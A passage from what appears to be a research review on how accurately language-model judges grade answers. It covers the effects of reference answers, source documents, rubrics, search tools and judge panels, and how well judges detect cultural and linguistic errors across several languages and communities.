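Newer judges do far better on the older tests. GPT-4o scored 57% on JudgeBench in the original study, and o3-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 81%. Norman and colleagues measured 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that even openly available judge models had reached 82.6% by September 2026. This is expected if grading depends on being able to answer, because the newer models can also solve many more of the questions.

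A judge may not need to be one of the strongest models to grade work that shows its steps. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared model judges with human graders on 200 written proofs. Several cheap models matched the graders' pass-or-fail decisions about as often as leading models that cost ten to a hundred times as much. The leading models were somewhat better at ranking proofs by quality, and 200 proofs are too few to rule out a modest difference in pass-or-fail agreement.

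A test from November 2026 shows that a strong judge can still fail when it lacks the facts. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon ones. Some asked for a figure from a single paper, and others for a median or a trend across hundreds of papers. The team calculated the right answers from a database of 45,441 measured devices. Six systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20% were right. Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models graded them with and without the right answer:

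| Judge | Right answer supplied? | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11% | 31% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 46% | 41% | 0.09 |

When given the right answer, Opus made almost no mistakes. Without it, Opus was usually strict, as the formula from Chen and colleagues would predict, while Qwen3-14B passed nearly half of the wrong answers. But without the right answer, Opus did little better than chance on comparisons and trends, and passed 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper. A paper may report several devices, and an efficiency of 16.5% is as plausible for the best one as for one that the researchers made only for comparison.

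Opus passed 47% of the wrong answers from one of the six systems, which queried the database, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that searched the text of papers. As a result, it put the database system's accuracy at 66% when the true figure was 53%. These errors were probably harder to spot because a faulty database query, such as one that calculates a mean instead of a median, can still produce believable numbers. Across all six systems, Opus's two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out. It reported an overall accuracy of 23% when the true figure was 20%, so a developer who checked only the total would have thought the judge was reliable.

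A judge can miss errors that it shares with the system it grades. When Qwen3-14B graded without being given the right answers, it gave the top rank to a system that was Qwen3-14B itself, answering from memory. That system was right 4% of the time, and the judge passed 68% of its wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, also ranked that system first and passed 91% of its wrong answers.

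These questions are extreme, since no human expert could calculate a median over hundreds of papers from memory either. But they suggest that greater capability closes the gap on questions a model can learn to answer, but not on those that depend on information it doesn't have. A better model can overcome Sonnet's failure on research mathematics by reasoning, but it can't work out that a legislature repealed a rule last month, or which of several devices a figure in an unseen paper describes. Supplying the missing information can help a great deal. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised the average of a judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.65 to 0.92.

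Once models reliably answer the questions developers test them on, developers move on to harder ones, where the newest judge may be no more accurate than the newest system. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for corrected scores applies there too.

A developer can estimate how many of the questions a judge could answer itself by having it answer a sample before it grades anything. Chen and colleagues recommend this as a first screen that takes little work, although it requires some questions with known answers. They also warn against relying on published benchmark scores. Sonnet got 84% of the graduate science questions right when they counted only the attempts it finished, but 63% when they counted unfinished attempts as failures. The screen can rule a judge out, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is reliable, because the judge may still share errors with the system it grades.

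A developer could also let the judge answer "not sure" and send those cases to people. The human graders in the finance study had that option, but the judges in both that study and the solar cell study had to call each answer correct or incorrect. Adding the option would work only if the judge were less confident when it was wrong, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found almost no such difference in the models it tested on search results.

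## Whether references, sources and search tools solve the problem

A judge may be unable to grade an answer about a landlord's notice period because it lacks the current rule. A developer can paste in the law as a source, supply the right answer as a reference, have an expert write a rubric, or let the judge search for the law. The developer can also have several judges vote, which needs no extra material. Sources, references and rubrics can improve a judge a great deal, but someone usually has to find or write them and keep them up to date.

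### Giving the judge the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 study by three researchers at the company Hosho, measured how much a source helps a judge model. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieves three passages and replies that they don't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply reported no errors in three attempts. When also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

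The main test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims with and without the document. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Without the document, Opus did about as poorly as the other two models, although it costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

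A model can't close this gap by reasoning better. Suppose the chatbot gives the same reply about the second floor in two cases. In one, the passages contain a price range, so the reply is wrong. In the other, they don't mention cost, so it is right. A judge given only the reply has the same input both times, so it has no basis for different verdicts, and any single verdict will be wrong in one of the cases. The data-processing inequality in information theory states the general principle that processing an input can't add information the input doesn't carry.

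A more capable model might correctly estimate what a second floor usually costs, but it can't determine what those three passages said without seeing them. Still, the study acknowledges that three judges with similar scores don't establish an upper limit for judges that can't see the source.

The document helped much less with dialogues, where balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639, and with summaries of long documents, where it rose from 0.689 to 0.700, possibly because the judge couldn't find the relevant part. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Asking it to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint cut false alarms by about a seventh.

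Supplying the wrong source is worse than supplying none. With passages from a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right passages reduced them to 7.5. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right source did little harm, lowering recall by at most five points.

A source also lets the judge check only whether an answer is faithful to that source. If the developer pastes in last year's tenancy law, the judge will probably pass an answer that repeats a rule that has since been repealed.

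### When a reference answer helps and when it misleads

A reference can work even better than a source if a question has a single right answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions, the Hosho researchers' judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with only the question, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage arises because the right answers in this test repeat the reference, which makes them easy to recognise. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the judge did only slightly better with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

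On news summaries, the reference did harm. The researchers gave the judge a human-written summary of each article as the reference and asked it to find errors in other summaries:

| Material given with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

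Suppose an article about a fire reports its cause and the number of people injured. If the reference summary mentions only the injuries, a judge comparing another summary with it may treat a true sentence about the cause as unsupported. The judge did this even when it also had the article, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in a long text. This result comes from one judge and one collection of articles, but two further runs gave almost the same scores.

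A reference answer works well when a question has one right answer, such as the length of a notice period. Advice on how to negotiate with a landlord can take many good forms, and a judge given a single reference answer might reject most of them.

A judge may also fail to follow a reference that conflicts with the answer it would give itself. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question whose correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the wrong reference was either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or the name of a random person who wasn't a footballer. Thirteen judges then had to accept answers that matched the supplied reference and reject those that didn't.

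On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the right references to 49.8% with random wrong ones, no better than guessing. It often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. With plausible wrong references, its accuracy fell by 22 points instead of 49. When the wrong reference happened to match a judge's own answer, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges were not misunderstanding the task.

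Lee and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have largely overcome this limitation, although their paper calls it fundamental. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 49 points and the reasoning version lost 14. Prompting helped GPT-4o less. Firmer instructions to follow the reference cut its loss on those questions to 34 points, but telling it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

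Some resistance to an absurd reference may be useful, since references can contain mistakes. But Krumdick and colleagues found that judges tended to follow references that were only subtly wrong. The two studies suggest that older judges compared a reference with their own beliefs and followed it if it seemed plausible. Such a judge misses believable mistakes in references and may reject a correct reference that seems implausible. Lee and colleagues found smaller losses on facts that change quickly, presumably because models hold weaker beliefs about them. If so, a rule repealed last month after decades in force would be one of the harder cases.

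### Official answers and expert criteria

Two studies of regulation show how well a language model can judge answers when it has good material from experts. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 questions about fire safety sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o graded chatbots' answers against the official ones. When it graded its own answers, its verdicts matched those of human raters 88% of the time.

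Most of the disagreements arose because the judge was stricter than the human raters. It failed an answer that they accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and passed one that they rejected in only 0.9%. Its discrimination was therefore 0.82, but it passed 62% of answers while the raters passed 72%. It was especially likely to fail a good answer when the official one was short and the chatbot had added detail. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and the relevant laws in front of them. Their agreement with the judge shows that GPT-4o could apply an official answer, but doesn't show whether it knew fire-safety law.

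A rubric can reduce this strictness by specifying which details matter. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, wrote 110 questions about the European Union's AI Act, each with up to five criteria. For a question about how the Act defines risk, the only criterion was that the answer mention a combination of the probability and severity of harm. In early tests, judges agreed more closely with the question's author when they used such criteria than when they used a reference answer.

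GPT-5.4 then judged answers from eight systems. A reviewer checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. About half came from cases in which the judge had failed an answer or given different verdicts across runs. In two of the 50 cases the judge's three runs disagreed, so a less favorable choice of run would have reduced the agreement to 48. The result is encouraging, but 15 of the verdicts concerned tone, and checking an existing verdict is an easier test than grading the answer independently.

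A judge with a rubric checks mainly what the rubric mentions. As Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that meets every criterion but adds an invented legal duty may still pass. The judge also applies the preferences of whoever wrote the rubric. One criterion required a clear "no", so "not necessarily" counted as a failure, and answers failed in 45 of 48 judgments.

Agreement is lower when the criteria take more interpretation. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' replies to health questions, includes physicians' verdicts on whether replies meet particular criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that three LLM judges matched the physicians' majority verdict 70%, 76% and 80% of the time, even though OpenAI had refined the criteria for use by a model. The criteria mostly describe how a chatbot should respond, which is presumably harder to check than whether a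 reply mentions Article 26. The paper doesn't report how often one physician agrees with the others, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the LLM judges' errors.

### Letting the judge search

A judge with tools can look for the missing information itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the judge chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, adds the result to its notes, and then either chooses another action or gives its verdict. To grade the answer about notice periods, it might pick out the claim "two months", search for the tenancy law, open the relevant section and check its date. Code execution and search are the most common tools in the judges the survey covers.

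Giving judges tools appears to be the only remedy that doesn't require people to prepare something for each question, but the evidence that it improves judging is mixed. You et al. compared five judges that use tools or several checking steps with three that only reason before answering, all running on small models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges prefer correct answers regardless of style, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 84%, while the best judge without tools scored 74%. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 67% and the best judge without tools scored 68%. The other four judges that use tools or several checking steps scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%.

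On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge had a clear advantage in maths and coding, where running a program can settle a question. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions it scored 61%, while the judges without tools scored 64% to 68%. The judges differ in their underlying models and training, so the tools alone may not explain these gaps. You et al. also point out that such benchmarks barely test whether a judge can find missing evidence. It is therefore unclear how much search improves a judge's accuracy on facts.

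The Korean study gives some idea of how much search might help, because it tested search for answering questions. The judge with the official answers marked 25% of GPT-4o's answers correct when GPT-4o had no documents, 44% when it had five documents from a search, and 59% when it had the right documents. Search therefore raised the score a little over half as much as the right documents did.

Search can miss documents needed to answer a question. For example, one question asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a floor is legally "windowless". A search easily finds the provision that defines windowless floors, but that provision cites a separate decree on buildings for the method of measuring floor area. Even the best general-purpose search, which followed such citations, put only 55% of the relevant documents among its first ten results.

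A judge also needs to detect when it hasn't found enough evidence. Chae and colleagues gave models one of the two documents needed to answer a multiple-choice question and told them to say if the answer wasn't there. GPT-4o did so 72% of the time, and four other models did so between 43% and 54%. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but a judge that stops searching too early faces the same problem and may give a confident verdict on partial evidence.

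Search can also lead the judge and the system to the same error. If both find the same outdated web page, the judge will mark the system's mistake as correct. Faggioli and colleagues make the broader point that any information software can collect for a judge is also available to the system that the judge grades.

### Checking whether a document is still in force

A judge that finds the right law still has to check whether it is current. One solution is a record of which documents have replaced which, but such records are often incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges without this information. They wrote answers citing 48 technical standards for the internet that newer standards had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both versions, but no statement that one replaced the other.

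When the judges also had a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple program that looks up each document in the record would catch all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the old standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught:

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Texts, incomplete record and a warning |
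|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than without it, and usually accepted the outdated citation without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped the judges catch few of the outdated citations that the record had caused them to miss. Relying on the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. But when the record is wrong, a judge that relies on it completely does no better than a simple lookup.

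Warning the judges that the record was incomplete returned three of the four to roughly their performance without the record, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of 48 standards outdated when they had been updated but were still in force, compared with none when it relied on the record. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. A developer who adds such a warning should therefore count false alarms as well as correct detections.

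The samples are small, and most of the replacement standards had nearly the same titles as the ones they replaced. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 outdated citations from the texts alone, and Gemma caught 2. Shah and colleagues note that an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original, so outdated legal documents could be harder for model judges to spot than outdated technical standards.

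### Asking several judges

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same answers, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that real judges are closer to the second case. It compares three LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. For a similar model, Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Some of these "errors" may be correct verdicts that the human labels got wrong, which would make the panel look worse than it is, but this seems unlikely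 to explain the whole pattern.

The researchers also tried sending only the low-confidence verdicts from Jev or Decider to an LLM judge. This saved money, but it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the human labels to choose the confidence cut-off. Using more expensive LLM judges as the second stage gained at most 1.7 points. Combining judges can remove some of their individual quirks, but it doesn't add facts that all of them lack.

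### Where the human work goes

People have less to do when the task already includes the complete source. A developer checking summaries of news articles can pass each article to the judge automatically, and nobody has to write a reference. People still need to grade a sample to find out how often the judge is wrong.

With references and rubrics, experts do most of their work before the grading starts. The 110 sets of criteria for the AI Act were used to grade 1,760 answers, because eight systems each answered every question in two conditions. If each set took an hour to write, as each finance question and its reference did in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, experts would spend less than four minutes per answer. That time falls further whenever a developer tests another version on the same questions. It would not fall for new questions from real users, because each would need its own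 criteria and be graded only once.

Even a fixed set of questions needs updating. The AI Act criteria reflected the law as of 1 May 2026. An amendment with new deadlines took effect on 27 July, while Virgolin and colleagues were still testing systems. They had instructed the judge never to question the criteria, so a system that correctly applied the new deadlines could have lost marks for it. Before anyone reuses the questions to test knowledge of current law, an expert will have to find and rewrite the criteria the amendment affects.

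## Whether judges notice cultural errors

An expert updating a criterion about the AI Act can work from the published law, but many of the mistakes that local readers notice aren't written down anywhere. The Bangladeshi coffee shop and Indonesian jasmine examples in *JuICE* contain no false statements, but they feel wrong to people who live in those countries.

*JuICE* calls errors like these thick. The word comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, for whom a "thick" description of behaviour included what it meant to the people involved. A thin error is one that a careful outsider could find with a dictionary or an encyclopedia, such as a misspelt word or the wrong date for a festival. Finding a thick error takes a sense of what fits, which people mostly acquire by living somewhere. The dataset uses seven categories:

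| Category | Kind | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | A mechanical mistake in the language |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A false statement about a culture that a reader can check |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | The wrong tone or register |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Cultural elements that clash with each other |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | A cultural concept stretched too far or drawn too narrowly |
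| Cultural connotation error | Thick | A symbol used without regard to its associations, like the jasmine |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | Necessary cultural context left out |

### Searching 1,050 responses for errors

For *JuICE*, three models wrote stories, creative ideas and how-to advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They wrote 1,050 responses, in English for all four countries and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali. Another model then corrected the grammar so that small slips wouldn't distract readers from cultural errors.

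Forty-four native speakers, who had all spent at least half their lives in the relevant country, looked for errors in two stages. In the first, two speakers were assigned to each response, and they independently marked the phrases that seemed wrong and explained why. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. In the second stage, each speaker checked the other's marks, and both checked the models' marks. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, about 40% of them thick.

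Ten judges then searched the responses without seeing these marks. A judge got credit for an error if the words it marked overlapped with the marked words in the dataset by more than a fifth of all the words in either. The five best judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
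| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Even the best judge missed almost half of the errors, and more than half of the phrases it marked were not listed as errors in the dataset. Some of those may be real errors, since one dissenting checker was enough to remove an error from the dataset. The judges did better on thin errors. The six strongest found 38% to 69% of the cultural inaccuracies, 25% to 55% of the connotation errors, and 19% to 31% of the cases of missing context. Missing context is probably the hardest to notice because every phrase in the text can be correct.

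In a simpler test, the judges only had to say whether a sentence contained an error, and most sentences did not. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly but caught only 24% of those with errors.

Two models proposed errors for this dataset, and the two judges with the highest F1 are their successors, so they may share the earlier models' tendencies. The researchers therefore also scored the judges on only the errors that people had found themselves. Gemini 3 Flash caught the most, at 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46%. No judge had an F1 above 0.26 on this subset, but that figure is hard to interpret because a judge presumably lost precision whenever it marked a real error that only the models had found.

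Native speakers seem to miss many errors that they accept once shown. They found an average of 2.26 errors per response, while the finished dataset has about seven. If the average counts both annotators together, they noticed only about a third of the errors that they or their colleagues later accepted, so the judges' 48% should not be compared with a perfect human score. People and judges also notice different kinds of errors. Of the errors that people found, 46.5% were thick, compared with 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% for GPT-5.1. Agreeing that a highlighted phrase is wrong is easier than noticing it, so some of the errors that the models contributed may not have bothered an ordinary reader.

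Describing thick errors to the judge helped a little. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 31B a definition and examples of each category, its recall rose by 6.8 points for thick errors and 4.5 points for thin ones, but its precision fell by about eight points. As a result, its F1 rose by only one point. Examples of thin errors alone reduced its recall in four of the five thick categories. The examples seem to have changed what Gemma looked for without giving it any local knowledge.

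Checking responses against outside sources didn't solve the problem either. *JuICE* tested an existing method that splits a response into factual claims and checks each one. Its F1 against the human annotations was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. Checking a response against documented customs also missed errors. One chatbot wrote that Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream, and the check accepted this because garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. Korean annotators marked the sentence as unnatural, since nobody there makes such desserts.

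*JuICE* classifies the black garlic error as incoherence, though it could just as well be a factual error. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted most of the errors into categories. On a sample of 191, its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.59 between people. The overall contrast between thin and thick errors is probably sound, but the recall for any one category is less certain than it looks.

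### Stories for five African communities

A developer may not need a judge to find every error if the judge can tell which stories fit a culture better overall. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Cultural Alignment* with 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Seven models wrote the stories for five communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Nineteen people from these communities scored the stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted their own culture. Five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, scored the same words and pictures on the same scale.

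| Community | Judges' correlation with community scores | Agreement among community members |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Hausa | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Xichangana | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

The last column is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the raters give identical scores. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did, so unusually noisy human scores don't explain the judges' low correlation with them. With about 40 stories per community, a measured correlation of 0.30 could reflect a true value anywhere from zero to about 0.56, but even the top of that range is well below the result for Luo. The study doesn't establish why the same judges did so much better for Luo than for AmaXhosa.

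For Xichangana, the correlation matters less than the size of the scores. Community members gave the stories an average of 24.5, with little variation, while the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. A developer who relied on the judges would have thought the stories were fairly good. For Kikuyu, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored the stories 14 to 16 points too low. A calibration set could correct errors like these, but each community would need its own, because a correction based on Xichangana scores would lower the Kikuyu scores further.

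Group discussions with the raters showed some of the errors that the judges had to notice. Some were basic. One story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food, and Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa raters all objected to *sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish. Other errors took more local knowledge to notice. A Xichangana rater explained that wearing a hat to a medical appointment is disrespectful, and another said that the stories' Portuguese was fluent but sounded Brazilian.

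Many stories had no obvious mistakes but no local detail either. An AmaXhosa rater described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Judges in *JuICE* rarely caught this kind of omission. Such omissions may explain part of the inflated Xichangana scores, because a judge looking for mistakes would find few in a generic story.

The inflation may also occur because models rarely give low marks, which would make them overrate bad stories from any culture. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), six models rated American and Chinese images on a five-point scale, and only 6% to 16% of each model's ratings were a 1 or a 2. A tendency to avoid low marks can't explain the low Kikuyu scores, though.

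Smaller and older judges had similar problems. In *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025), seven small models adapted American maths problems for Indian readers. One model turned Billy, who sells DVDs on a Tuesday, into Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. The names changed, but selling CDs has no connection with the festival. Five raters from different parts of India gave the seven models average scores between 0.75 and 2.68 out of 5 for cultural relevance. Mistral 7B, one of the two judges, scored every model between 3.2 and 3.4. It ranked the model that the raters scored at 0.75 above two that they scored at almost 2.

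### Weak language skills and missing knowledge

A judge might miss a cultural error because it handles the language poorly or because it lacks knowledge of the culture. More training text in the language could fix the first problem without fixing the second. The five-community study mostly points to a lack of cultural knowledge, since the stories were in English or Portuguese, which the judges presumably handle well.

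The judges' errors on Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, came from weak language skill rather than ignorance of Bashkir customs. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), judges' scores for Bashkir text correlated with native speakers' scores for grammar (0.46) and coherence (0.33). The correlation for whether the text was good Bashkir was only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. On that criterion, the judges scored a GPT-2 model's output above that of a much larger Russian model, while native speakers ranked them the other way round.

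A study of Igbo, a language with about 30 million speakers in Nigeria, found almost the opposite. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked eight models to explain such things as what a family understands when a kola nut breaks into exactly five pieces. A native-speaking linguist marked the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria, and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked those of the seven other models. The table gives their weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement:

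| Criterion | What it measures | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | Whether the answer is grammatical and readable | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Whether it suits the situation | 0.26 |
| Epistemic fidelity | Whether what it says about the culture is true | About 0.1 |
| Representational richness | How much depth of cultural knowledge it shows | About 0.1 |

The judge's scores separated good language from bad but were far too high for cultural knowledge. It also scored pragmatic proficiency too high, by 0.8 points on average, but ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the linguist did (a rank correlation of 0.88). A calibration set could fix most of that error, but it would do little for epistemic fidelity, where the judge's scores had little connection with the linguist's.

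These results come from an older judge and a single human marker. The linguist also gave every answer the same mark for epistemic fidelity as for representational richness, so the two low kappas are one result. Most of those marks were zero, which by itself tends to lower kappa. Still, the result is what one would expect if the judge was relying on its own knowledge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the questions itself, the linguist considered only 26% of its explanations fully correct.

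Uzor and colleagues also compared questions in English with the same questions in Igbo. For six of the eight models, the change of language made no significant difference to epistemic fidelity, while linguistic quality fell significantly for five. Most models knew little about Igbo culture in either language. (Some scores were so close to zero in English that they could hardly fall any further.)

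Other evidence suggests that language is often the smaller obstacle. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.7 to 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, Chinese or Arabic. For English stories about some of the same cultures, the correlations were moderate, zero or negative. Human raters also agreed less with each other about the English stories, perhaps because local traditions sound less natural in English, so the lower correlations are not entirely due to the judge.

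*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,090 original riddles from 61 communities. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate", because Germans write the day before the month and several turning points in their history fell on 9 November. For five of the hardest communities, translating the riddles into English closed only about a fifth of the accuracy gap with communities whose languages are widely used. Missing knowledge therefore seems to account for most of the difficulty, although translation can lose clues and the test involved solving riddles rather than judging answers.

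*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) separates skill at judging from knowledge of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 questions about Korean topics, collected answers from 31 models and compared judges' marks with those of 15 human annotators. A model's ability to judge English answers predicted how well it judged Korean ones, so judging skill seems to carry over from one language to another. After the researchers allowed for model size, a model's scores on tests of Korean ability predicted almost nothing about how well it judged Korean answers.

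Knowledge of the facts didn't carry over as well. An annotator planted false information in good Korean answers, and three reviewers confirmed 54 of the errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each noticed nine of them. Of the 34 errors that changed a single word, GPT-4o noticed one and Claude none. Both did better when they could compare the false version with the original, with GPT-4o identifying 26 of the 54 errors and Claude 32. However, the study overstates how well the human reviewers did, because they judged passages that the annotator had already pointed out, and the researchers discarded another 34 planted errors that the reviewers couldn't identify. Both models are also two years out of date.

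### Judges that agreed with people

Three other studies found that judges agreed with people on cultural questions about as well as people agreed with each other, or not much less. Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, asked models whether a piece of behaviour was acceptable in a particular culture and had them explain why. GPT-5 then graded the explanations on one of four qualities, depending on the source of the question:

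- Coverage: does the explanation include every essential part of the custom?
- Specificity: does it describe the custom of the particular ethnic, religious or regional group, and not just the country's?
- Connotation: does it interpret a cultural symbol correctly?
- Coherence: does it connect the person, the situation and the custom?

GPT-5's scores on a sample of 400 responses correlated with those of three trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81. Its kappa with them on whether a response was correct overall was 0.79, compared with 0.82 between the annotators. The correlation was highest for connotation, although judges in *JuICE* often missed connotation errors.

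Vo and Koyejo also examined the 78 responses on which the judge and the annotators differed most. In 38% of them, the problem was a fine distinction between subgroups. In 32%, customs conflicted and the judge missed which one mattered more. In another 24%, the judge mistook length for coherence, and adjusting for length raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81. The other two problems are closer to thick errors, and a simple adjustment is less likely to remove them.

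*CulturalRiddles* has the largest comparison. Native speakers from 57 communities labelled 68,067 different answers to the riddles, and two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded many of the same answers. On about 4,000 answers that two people had labelled, the kappa for correctness was 0.80 between the two people and between 0.79 and 0.81 for each judge with either person. On a sample of about 25,000 answers, the judges' kappas were 0.83 and 0.84.

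The judges still made systematic mistakes, about two thirds of which they shared. They rejected between 25% and 29% of answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the official one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had marked correct. They were also too lenient with the strongest systems. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. This error favours the systems that a developer would most want to tell apart, probably because strong models give more plausible wrong answers.

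Disagreement between the two judges was a useful sign that an answer was hard to assess. When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the two people also disagreed 27% of the time, about eight times as often as when the judges agreed. Nguyen and colleagues used the judges' score for an answer only if both judges gave the same one. This filters out some hard cases, but not mistakes that both judges make.

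In the third study, the judges were stricter than people. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of customs in 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, a public reference work, and had a model turn them into 9,261 everyday situations. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is not to open it straight away, so good advice to the host is to put it aside.

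Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, rated whether models' advice followed the custom fully, partly or not at all. Three people gave 105 verdicts on the same kind of responses, and the judges matched them 86% and 87% of the time, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. When a judge rated advice as following the custom, people agreed 96% of the time. Most disagreements were therefore over advice that a judge marked down but a person accepted.

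*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) had native speakers and GPT-5.2 score a sample of 100 tutoring answers in ten African languages. The native speakers here also gave higher marks than the judge on most qualities, particularly teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. So it isn't safe to assume that LLM judges generally overrate cultural fit.

### Whether a supplied answer explains the difference

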